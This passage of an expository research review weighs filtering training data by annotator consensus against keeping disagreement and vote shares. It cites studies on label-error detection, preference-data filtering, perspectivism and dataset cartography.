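| Clothing1M | real-world labels | 38% | 41.6% |
| Food-101N | real-world labels | 19% | 66.3% |

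Errors are easier to find when they are more common, so the rows aren't all comparable. But the method missed a larger share of human errors at a 40% error rate than of random errors at either 20% or 50%. This is probably because people mislabel pictures that resemble another class, and the model makes the same mistake.

Some of the shortfall is specific to confident learning. Pickler and colleagues' preferred detector averages the model's predictions over the whole of training. Data maps, which chart how a model's confidence in each label changes during training, share this idea. On the majority labels in CIFAR-10N, confident learning missed 54.6% of the errors when the number of flagged examples was set automatically, while the preferred detector missed 44.6% with the same number of flags. Both figures count any label that differs from the original CIFAR-10 label as an error, even if the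 picture is so blurred that people could reasonably disagree. Separating errors from reasonable disagreements would require labels with recorded reasons, like those that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a larger check. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices. The researchers reviewed every page and found that 11.8% of the 40,000 test labels were wrong or doubtful. They then ran cleanlab with its default settings on the predictions of eleven models. Depending on the model, cleanlab estimated that only 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong. It flagged 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels the researchers had judged wrong or doubtful, and these made up 40% to 57% of all the labels it flagged.

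An estimate this far below the true rate suggests that the noise isn't class-conditional. The proof for Rank Pruning rules out underestimates under class-conditional noise, though it doesn't apply exactly to confident learning. The errors in RVL-CDIP follow a pattern that a model can learn. In the whole collection, the review moved 3,878 pages out of the "letter" category, and 3,253 of them were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labeled "letter" will predict "letter" for the next one, so the filter won't flag it. Among the test pages labeled "letter", 30.7% had bad labels, and cleanlab found about an eighth of them. The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors overall, probably because it had learned the dataset's labeling patterns best.

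These pages don't directly test split votes. The dataset's creators never published category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and some of the labels they count as wrong may have been reasonable readings of a vague category. By their count, pruning with the model that found the most errors would remove about 1,080 wrong labels and 1,450 correct ones from the test set and leave about 3,640 wrong labels in place.

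## The case for keeping only what evaluators agree on

Defenders of consensus filters think training on everything is usually worse than filtering, even though filters miss many errors and discard some good examples. Large models can learn wrong labels as well as right ones. Disputed examples add a lot of noise and little information, and clear ones are better for teaching a rule. Filtering also helps a developer say what a model should learn from its data.

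### How much error a model can tolerate

A filter doesn't have to be very accurate to help, as Northcutt and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 showed. Suppose that a share p of the labels is wrong, and that a filter keeps each correct label with probability a and each wrong one with probability b. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the remaining data as long as

p < a / (a + b).

A filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones leaves mostly correct labels unless more than 75% of the original labels were wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Model Collapse* that, with unlimited data, a simple two-class model becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and gets everything wrong above it. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%.

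Under the theorem, filtering therefore has no advantage when most labels are already right, because the errors cancel out with unlimited data. Real datasets are limited, so the experiments matter more. They concern model collapse, in which a model trained on another model's output does worse than the original.

In one experiment, a small model learned from 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Most of its answers were off by more than 1%. A new model trained on 10 million of these answers did worse than the original. When the researchers kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. They tested on fresh random matrices, so the filter did not affect the test.

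The other experiment used news summaries written by the language model Llama-2. The researchers kept the one-eighth of these summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Training on this subset gave better results than training on all the human summaries. The test set was unfiltered, but the researchers scored the results with the same word-overlap measure they had used to select the summaries, which favors this filter.

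Both filters compared answers with a known truth, which a consensus filter doesn't have. When a newer model, Llama-3, chose the summaries instead, the result was about the same as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 was the better summarizer. Training Llama-2 on the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability did produce a better model. Feng and colleagues suggest that these summaries were easy to learn from, and the new model was also trained on more articles than the original. The experiments are strong evidence for checking synthetic data, but weaker evidence for relying on models to judge it.

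### Clear cases and disputed ones

Guides for labeling street photographs often count anyone with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian, even a cyclist waiting at a traffic light. A model can't learn this rule from a photograph that doesn't show the cyclist's feet, because nobody can tell how it applies. The model may learn something irrelevant from the photograph, whatever label it gets.

Disputed items also give less information for the money. Suppose a builder buys one label for each of 100 items. If 97% of annotators would choose the same label for each item, about 97 of the purchased labels will match the majority's choice and 3 will not, a difference of 94. If only 60% would agree on each item, the difference falls to about 20.

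Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, measured the difference on tweets that five people had each labeled as offensive or not. They built three training sets of 900 tweets each, one for each possible vote split (5 to 0, 4 to 1 and 3 to 2). The test tweets came from all three levels of agreement. The scores below are F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

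| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4 to 1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3 to 2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| 3 to 2, with random labels | 900 | 0.505 |
| 5 to 0 and 4 to 1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 |

Training on the unanimous tweets alone worked as well as training on the whole set, which was three times as large. The labels on the 3-to-2 tweets were more useful than random ones, but adding these tweets to the other 1,800 slightly lowered the score. This is good evidence for dropping the most disputed items, and it comes from critics of the practice. Leonardelli and colleagues found that most of these disputes reflected real differences in interpretation, and they want more ambiguous tweets in datasets, especially in test sets.

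Hard cases can also make a model worse at easy ones. In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) had 20 people decide whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier word. They called a word easy if at least 17 people said yes or at most 2 did, very hard if 9 to 11 did, and hard otherwise. They trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of these words, repeated this over 25 random splits of the data, and tested it on easy and hard words separately.

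| Training words | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |

The classifier learned more about hard words from easy words than from other hard words. But adding hard words to the easy training words raised accuracy on hard words by 1.1 points and lowered it on easy words by 1.7 points.

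The researchers traced the harm to words with rare meanings. One text mentioned an observation deck, and a dictionary-based measure linked "deck" to "buy" because "deck" can also mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. Most annotators saw no connection. After training on cases like this, the classifier gave the dictionary measure less weight and so missed real links, such as the one between "stall" and "market". The classifier had only two measures as input and couldn't use context to choose the right meaning. A modern language model can, so it may have less trouble with these cases.

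### Tests that favor the filter

Filtering the test set by the same rule as the training set can make a filter look better than it is. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's experiment, training on easy words alone gives a lead of 1.7 points on a test of easy words. If easy and hard words count in proportion to how often they occurred in the texts, the lead shrinks to about half a point.

Public test sets can favor easy items even if nobody has filtered them. Leonardelli and colleagues had people relabel part of the test set for OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive tweets. The annotators agreed unanimously on about 76% of the relabeled tweets. The better entries averaged an F1 of 0.915 on those tweets but only 0.656 on tweets where the annotators split 3 to 2.

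Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, avoided this problem by filtering only the training data. They tried a mild and a strict threshold on five language tasks, most of which had five or ten labels per item. The scores are correlations for the two rating tasks, bias and sadness, and F1 for the others.

| Task | No filter | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
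| Rating bias in political blogs | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Checking whether a word has been stemmed correctly | 0.797 | 0.796 | not tested |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Labeling parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| Rating sadness in headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 |

Jamison and Gurevych report a significant benefit in four of the five tasks, but in one of those four, the political blogs, the mild filter helped only on the most disputed sentences and its overall score fell slightly. The strict filter did worse than no filter in every task where they tried it, which they attribute to a lack of training data. In the sentence-pair task, for example, it kept only about a quarter of the 800 pairs.

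Jamison and Gurevych's mild filter helped most on disputed test items, whereas Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that removing hard cases hurt performance on such items. The results may differ partly because Jamison and Gurevych chose the threshold that worked best on disputed items in separate development data, where several thresholds were possible. Some of the groups were also very small. For example, there were only 20 disputed headlines.

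Experts' disagreements follow a similar pattern. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) had seven pathologists classify 3,152 images of colon growths as benign or precancerous. The pathologists split 4 to 3 on about 17% of the images. The researchers trained image classifiers on different subsets and tested them all on the same 977 images, which they did not filter for agreement. They scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random precancerous image as more suspicious than a random benign one.

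| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 84.5% |
| All except 4-to-3 votes | 85.1% |
| 7-to-0 and 6-to-1 votes | 84.6% |
| 7-to-0 votes only | 79.9% |

Dropping the 4-to-3 images raised the score by 0.6 points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs, so it may be chance. But the score didn't fall, so a builder could save the cost of training on those images. Keeping only unanimous images lowered the score by 4.6 points. Some of that loss must come from having fewer images, because the researchers didn't keep the training set the same size.

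Even a mild filter can remove an important kind of example. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) trained a pedestrian detector on street photographs after removing the figures that people would find hardest to recognize as human. They used a model to estimate how annotators would vote, since the dataset stored only one label per figure. On both filtered and unfiltered tests, this detector raised fewer false alarms and had a higher overall F1 than one trained on unfiltered data. But it missed slightly more people, and it did worse on pedestrians who were 40% to 80% hidden, because the filter had removed many of them from training. Two of the researchers work for Quality Match, an annotation company.

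### Agreement in preference data

Preference data are a harder test for consensus filters, because people often have good reasons to prefer different responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators each chose the more engaging of two responses, and the researchers trained reward models on different versions of the votes. They then measured how often a model that directly compares both responses picked the annotators' choice.

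| Training data | Accuracy on one random vote per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every pair, with one random vote | 60.7% | 72.5% |
| Every pair, with all three votes | 61.5% | 72.1% |

Training on unanimous pairs gave the best result on the unanimous test and the worst of the three on the unfiltered test. The gaps were small, and a second type of reward model, which scores each response separately, did not show the same reversal. Still, a researcher who used only the unanimous test could have concluded that consensus filtering was best.

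A unanimous test makes real improvements easier to see, however. When annotators split 2 to 1, a model that always picks the majority's choice will still disagree with a random annotator a third of the time. In the table, training on unanimous pairs raises accuracy by 5.8 points on the unanimous test and by only 1.5 on the other test. Reporting both scores avoids choosing between a noisy test and one that leaves out disputed pairs.

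The Meta result also suggests that filtering can reduce the amount of training data needed, since training on only the unanimous pairs worked about as well as training on the full set. Yin and Shi likewise found that agreed pairs were more useful than an equal number of unfiltered ones. But filtering doesn't reduce the labeling work, because annotators have to vote on every pair to identify the unanimous ones. Nie, Guan and colleagues conclude that single votes are good enough for judging engagement, though they think factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

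The largest recent result in favor of filtering comes from the Chinese company Skywork. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. One filter kept a pair only if its original label matched a reward model trained on human-checked pairs and either a group of language models or the best reward model so far. In a trial with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model's score, whereas adding filtered pairs kept raising it. The scores came from public benchmarks that had not been filtered, although several of these test for objectively correct answers.

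Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been mislabeled. When the researchers reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the label on a pair that divides people evenly would add nothing useful. The result supports the claim that filters remove bad labels, but it also means that correcting those labels was better than discarding the pairs.

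In a smaller experiment, however, filtering by agreement among language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Language models did better when they were given similar pairs that people had already labeled. A consensus filter for preference data may therefore need some carefully checked human labels.

Filtering can also remove comparisons on which a single person has no clear preference. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had people rate statements about political questions on a seven-point scale. They turned the ratings into preference pairs and dropped every pair whose ratings were equal or only one point apart. The reward model trained on the remaining pairs did better than one trained with only exact ties removed, even on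 a test set that included one-point differences. They give no figures for the improvement.

The test set was therefore fairer than one filtered by the strict rule, although it still left out exact ties and raters who rated the same statement inconsistently when they saw it twice. The strict rule removed weak preferences but kept disagreements between people. If one person strongly agreed with a statement and another strongly disagreed, both could contribute pairs, because the reward model also took each person's own opinion as an input.

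Other methods remove or discount unreliable annotators instead of disputed items. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that dropping the least attentive fifth of simulated annotators raised a language model's win rate by about 5%, despite the loss of data. The simulated annotators varied in how attentive they were, so this is evidence about careless errors rather than reasonable disagreement.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a similar method that estimates how reliable each of 227 human annotators is and accounts for this during training. It raised one model's score on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 36.7 to 41.1. This result supports giving some votes less weight, but the method kept the disputed pairs. It could also mistake someone with unusual but consistent tastes for an unreliable annotator.

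Filtering can improve labels without leaving only easy examples. In *PADMÉ*, annotators checked 150 of the synthetic comparisons and rated their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). Their average confidence rose by only 0.02 over the two filters, so the remaining comparisons were about as hard to judge as before. The labels nevertheless matched the human majority more often after filtering.

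### Knowing what a model will learn

A developer may want to filter even if it doesn't improve accuracy. If five reviewers split over the teacher's request for ethnic slurs, training on one reviewer's answer lets that person decide the policy. Training on a mixture of answers can produce a policy that nobody chose. The developer can instead remove the request, ask whoever is responsible for the policy to settle it, and then write new examples that follow the decision.

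Clear instructions improve labels. When Skywork's annotators saw only a conversation and two responses, their filtering raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good response should contain, and 3.2 when they had a full set of rules and tools such as search engines. Schwirten and colleagues advise builders to look for gaps in the labeling guide and inspect ambiguous examples before removing any.

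According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for choosing people to label data was how well they agreed with its own researchers. Selecting annotators this way helps a company get the behavior it wants. But those annotators agree partly because of how the company chose them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that other informed people would give the same answer.

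## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

Critics of consensus filters argue that some examples have no single correct label, so they don't treat a split vote as a sign that something went wrong. They want dataset builders to keep disputed examples, along with a record of how annotators voted.

### From one true label to many

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue against the idea of a single correct answer. They asked annotators how two terms in a medical sentence were related. For a sentence linking gadolinium agents to a disease seen in patients with kidney failure, some chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". The official definitions differ, but Aroyo and Welty found that neither experts nor lay people could tell which relation a sentence expressed.

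They argued that disagreement among annotators carries information about the sentence. Annotators all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Annotators disagreed about a sentence that described using DDT against the insects that spread typhus while antibiotics were scarce. That sentence only implies how antibiotics and typhus are related.

Aroyo and Welty also doubted that more detailed instructions help. Under the guidelines for one 2002 dataset, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the capital to escape its chaos counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on a label that an ordinary reader would reject.

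Their broadest claim, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, goes far beyond this evidence. The case for keeping disagreement depends only on the weaker claim that some items have more than one reasonable label.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the weaker claim. They took 500 sentence pairs from five language-inference datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

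If disagreement were just noise around one true answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. The researchers fitted both a single curve and a mixture that could have several peaks to most of the ratings, then compared how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back. On 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a substantial second peak, and extra peaks usually helped predict the held-back ratings. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something is always forceful. However, most pairs had a single peak, so the usual assumption of one answer suited them.

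Extra context didn't settle the disputes. In a follow-up, the average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase. But tired raters should scatter their answers rather than split into two camps, and the evidence of separate camps also grew stronger.

For a dataset called ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues had 100 annotators label each sentence pair. They then recruited a second group to provide another 100 labels per item for a random sample. On a scale where 0 means identical vote shares and 1 means no overlap, the two groups differed by about 0.06 on SNLI items and 0.07 on MNLI items. The closest language models of the time differed from people by 0.22 and 0.31. Because the two groups' votes were so similar, the disagreement is unlikely to be an accident of who voted, although a widespread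 misreading of the task would also be reproducible.

Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. She divides the methods for handling it into those that resolve it, such as majority voting and filtering, and those that embrace it. She argues that filtering wastes data and can make models worse. Her evidence on performance is a study by Jamison and Gurevych, in which strict filters hurt performance but mild ones often helped. The study is therefore stronger evidence against requiring unanimity than against filtering in general.

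The broader program of keeping people's differing judgments is called perspectivism. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two versions. Weak perspectivism gathers several opinions on each item but may still reduce them to one label, for example by majority vote. Strong perspectivism keeps every label through training and testing, which rules out filters that discard disputed items. The simplest way to keep every label is to copy each item once for every vote it received.

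Basile and colleagues extend the argument to medicine, where agreement on grading slides of ovarian cancer can be as low as a kappa of 0.25. Experts often disagree, then, but each slide may still have one right grade that is hard to determine.

### The vote shares as the right target

If people differ for valid reasons, the critics argue, a model should learn how the votes are distributed. The mathematics of training supports this. Models commonly learn by paying a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the label in the training data. Suppose a share q of people label a pair "follows" and the rest choose "neither". If the model gives "follows" a probability of p, its average penalty over everyone's votes is

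−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. For the parachute pair, which split people 50 to 50, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 costs 2.31. But if the dataset stores only "follows", the penalty is −log p, and the model does best by becoming certain. A soft label avoids this.

The argument fails when the disagreement comes from mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences like "She began the book", where the reader must supply a missing action, such as reading. Annotators agreed so little that the researchers stopped after 76 examples, even though typically only one label was correct. A model trained on the share of votes each label received would learn to make the annotators' mistakes as often as they did. The researchers thought the annotators could have reached agreement by discussing what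 each had imagined.

Vote shares can also be hard to interpret. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that an even split can occur because every reader is unsure what happened, or because each is sure but they understand the sentence differently. "50%" is a sensible answer for a reader who is unsure, but if the sentence has two meanings, it would be more useful to point them out. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) therefore argues that models should learn to identify kinds of ambiguity, which vote shares alone don't reveal.

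Whether vote shares are the right target also depends on the model's purpose. They are right for predicting how people will read a sentence, provided the voters resemble those people, but wrong for deciding whether a patient has a disease.

### Minorities that a majority vote hides

The second argument is about whose judgments remain after filtering. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained on combined labels may reproduce the majority's perspective.

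Consensus filtering can almost eliminate from the data a view that nearly a third of people hold. Suppose that 30% of people consistently find a certain kind of joke offensive and the other 70% don't. If five people chosen at random vote on each joke, the majority label will be "offensive" for only 16% of the jokes. Keeping only the jokes with unanimous votes leaves 17% of them, and only 1.4% of those are labeled "offensive".

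The vote counts would look the same if every annotator chose "offensive" at random 30% of the time. The argument therefore requires that the same people dissent on similar items, and a builder can check this only with a record of who cast each vote. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reports a case study in which annotators judged each other's labels. Some were consistently stricter than others, and the disagreements followed patterns that random error wouldn't produce. Basile and colleagues describe an experiment that grouped hate-speech annotators by their votes and found patterns related to the annotators' social backgrounds.

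In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) looked for minority views in models trained on three collections of social media posts, including the tweets from Leonardelli and colleagues' study. One model learned the combined label for each post, and another learned to predict each annotator's label. On posts where the first model gave the combined label a probability below one half, the second was more confident about the minority's votes than about the majority's. The researchers conclude that the second model had learned from votes that aggregation discards.

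This evidence is weaker than it seems. The first model already had low confidence in the combined label on those posts, so their wording may have favored the minority's answer, and some of the majorities may have been wrong. Across all posts, the second model had higher confidence in the majority's votes.

Keeping every vote still leaves out the views of people who were never asked to annotate. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which the sample has to reflect the population. They want builders to recruit annotators accordingly and publish individual votes, because they regard the diversity of human values as worth preserving for its own sake. One measure they suggest is "minority regret", which is how much worse a shared model serves a minority than a model built for that group would.

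That is partly a moral claim, so better accuracy on majority labels can't refute it. Soft labels aren't enough to satisfy it either, because they record how many people dissented but not who they were.

### Guidance where people disagree

A deployed model will be given disputed cases whether or not its training set contained any. On ChaosNLI, language models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. This drop overstates the problem, because an item hardly has a right answer to score against when people split evenly on it. But a model that can't recognize such a split may give a confident answer where it should express doubt or ask a person.

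Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can predict how people's votes split when labeling hate speech, emotions and chatbot responses. Models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came closer to the human vote shares than comparable chat models in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on the most disputed items.

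This result fits the worry that training a model on single right answers makes it overlook disagreement. But the researchers compared finished models that differed in training method, so the result is only indirect evidence about filtering.

To help, disputed examples also have to teach a model something that clear ones don't. In the experiments by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman and by Leonardelli and colleagues, classifiers learned less from disputed examples than from clear ones. These results count against using disputed examples to teach a single answer, but they don't show whether such examples could teach a model to recognize a dispute, because neither study measured that.

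Aroyo and Welty kept disputed sentences in the training data but gave them less weight. They weighted each sentence by a clarity score, which is 1 if every annotator chooses the same relation and about 0.71 if the votes divide evenly between two. They reasoned that a model shouldn't treat a sentence that confused people as a strong example.

### Careless raters, few votes and single policies

Critics of consensus filtering propose screening out annotators who may be careless and keeping the disputed items. For the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, 40% of applicants failed a test of five easy questions, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers later blocked 14% of workers for poor performance. Large disagreements remained even after this screening.

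Aroyo and Welty flag workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with anyone. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. The rule protects a minority with several members on the panel, but it could flag a lone member of a minority as careless.

Errors seem to explain only some of the disagreement in preference data. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error. A filter that removed every disputed example would therefore discard mostly examples where the disagreement came at least partly from other causes.

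Small panels raise a different problem. If a share q of people would choose a label, the share in a random panel of n typically misses q by about

√(q(1 − q)/n).

For an evenly divided item, the standard error of the vote share is 22 percentage points with five votes, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall pattern of votes stabilized at 15 to 20 annotators per sentence, far more than most dataset builders can afford.

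These errors matter less across a large dataset. One vote on each of 1,000 evenly divided pairs produces roughly 500 votes for each label, and a model can learn the balance if it can detect that the pairs are alike. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares disagreement about texts and pictures, collected five votes per item. Its main results on disagreement stayed stable when the researchers left out one vote at a time. That supports conclusions about groups of items, though five votes remain a poor guide to any single item. A filter, however, uses the same few votes to decide on each item.

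The objection about policy is harder to answer, because training a chatbot to copy a three-to-two vote on the teacher's request for ethnic slurs could make it answer 60% of the time, which no reviewer wanted. Xu and colleagues point to courts, where a majority of judges can issue a binding ruling while the others record their dissent. A developer could likewise train the chatbot on one decision and keep the opposing votes and reasons for later reviews of the policy.

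Under this reply, the chatbot's behavior no longer has to match the vote shares, but the developer still has a reason to keep the request, because the ruling provides a label to train on. Reward models and safety classifiers, by contrast, can output a divided vote and leave the decision to someone else. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend passing uncertainty along in this way.

### What researchers do with split votes

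Keeping the votes is still rare in published research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing. The table shows how the papers turned conflicting judgments into final labels.

| Method | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None described | 77.4% | 75.6% |
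| Majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Discussion until annotators agree | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Vote shares kept | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Any other method | 5.1% | 6.3% |

The first row includes tasks with only one annotator per item and tasks in which researchers averaged the ratings. Of the 464 tasks from 2022 onward with a described method, 49% used a majority vote and about 2% kept the vote shares. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven conferences, call this habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

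Researchers keep vote shares more often when they ask for ratings on subjective topics such as hate speech. For these topics, Kunilovskaya and colleagues report 50% for majority voting and 25% for vote shares. But they found only 14 tasks of any kind that kept the shares, so the second figure is based on very few cases. The language model's answers about these methods matched human-checked answers about 80% of the time. The survey also leaves out companies' private training data, and about half of the tasks evaluated a model's output rather than creating a dataset.

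Both Plank and Xu et al. ask dataset builders to publish individual votes, which takes little extra work once they have collected them. HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of five annotators' scores. A later update added the individual scores, so anyone who trains on the data can now choose which disputed examples to keep.

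## Whether ambiguous examples help models on new kinds of data

Keeping disputed examples is worthwhile only if they improve the trained model. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues' *Dataset Cartography* (2020) provides the best-known evidence from out-of-distribution tests, which use independently collected data. It showed that a model trained only on the third of a dataset where its predictions had been least stable could beat one trained on the whole dataset. The examples in that third are not always the ones people disagree about.

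### How a data map works

Models usually train for several epochs, each of which is one pass through the training set. At the end of every epoch, Swayamdipta and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's label. If p_e is the probability after epoch e, and there are E epochs, then

confidence = (p_1 + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [(p_1 − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²] / E ).

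Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the given label, whether or not that label is right, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. The researchers also computed correctness, the share of epochs in which the model's top choice matched the given label.

A data map plots every example by its confidence and variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues call an example easy to learn if it has high confidence and low variability, hard to learn if both are low, and ambiguous if its variability is high. "Model-ambiguous" is a clearer name for the last group, because variability isn't based on human votes.

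The table shows five invented examples from a model that trains for six epochs.

| Probability of the label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | easy to learn |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | hard to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.26 | model-ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.36 | model-ambiguous |
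| 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | none of the three |

The fourth example has the highest variability because the model learned it late and was nearly certain by the end. People might still find it clear. In the fifth, the model gives the label a 50% probability throughout, which would be a good forecast of the votes on the parachute pair. Its variability is almost zero, so a builder who selected examples with high variability would leave it out.

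A data map depends on the model as well as the dataset. When the researchers repeated training on one dataset with different random seeds, both measures stayed fairly stable, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs. But an example can fall in a different region of the map when they use a different kind of model.

### Training on a third of the data

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They trained new copies of the model on different thirds of each dataset. Because the subsets were the same size, differences in how these copies performed can't come from the amount of data.

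The most detailed results are for WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank and two possible fillers. In one example, a group enjoyed a meeting but not a play because the blank was dull, and the answer is "play". The out-of-distribution test was 424 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older collection that WinoGrande was modeled on. The scores are accuracies averaged over three runs.

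| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest correctness | 70.8% | 84.1% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |

Training on the model-ambiguous third of the data gave out-of-distribution accuracy 1.6 points higher than training on the whole dataset. On 424 questions, that is about seven more right answers, so this result alone would be weak evidence that training on a third of the data is better than training on all of it.

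Results on the other three datasets were in the same direction. For SNLI and MNLI, the two collections of sentence pairs, the out-of-distribution test was NLI Diagnostics, a set of about 1,100 handwritten pairs. For QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the test was Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences.

| Training set | Out-of-distribution test | All | Random third | Lowest-confidence third | Model-ambiguous third |
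|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

Models trained on the model-ambiguous third of these datasets scored within a point of models trained on the full set when the test data came from the same source as the training data. The SNLI and MNLI figures are the best of three runs, which inflates all of them and favors subsets whose results vary more from run to run. The QNLI result is the strongest of the four. It averages three runs, and the 2.2-point lead over the full dataset is more than 100 of the 5,324 test questions.

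The method still requires training a model on the full dataset to draw the map. It also fails when the subset is too small. Models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or less, did no better than guessing, even after several restarts. Random subsets of the same sizes worked until they shrank to 1% of the data.

Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples fixed the problem. The model then did better on WinoGrande's own questions than one trained on a random subset, but on out-of-distribution data it did no better and sometimes worse. Someone training a model on little data therefore needs clear examples, and may gain nothing on new kinds of data by favoring ambiguous ones.

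The high-confidence third most resembles what a consensus filter keeps. It contains examples to whose labels the model gave high probability through most of training, and confident learning similarly keeps labels that match a model's predictions. The high-correctness third resembles the output of a unanimity filter that counts each epoch's prediction as a vote. Models trained on either subset did worse than those trained on a random third, by 1.5 to 1.7 points out of distribution and by 2.5 to 3.9 points on WinoGrande.

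This is good evidence against keeping only the clearest examples, but weaker evidence against a mild filter, which might drop a tenth of the data and leave many moderately difficult examples. None of these runs removed only the model-ambiguous third and trained on the rest.

Yin and Shi got the opposite result with preference data, where agreed pairs were more useful than an equal number of unfiltered ones. Label quality may explain the difference. WinoGrande's builders had checked its labels rigorously, so a filter had few errors to remove and mostly discarded useful examples.

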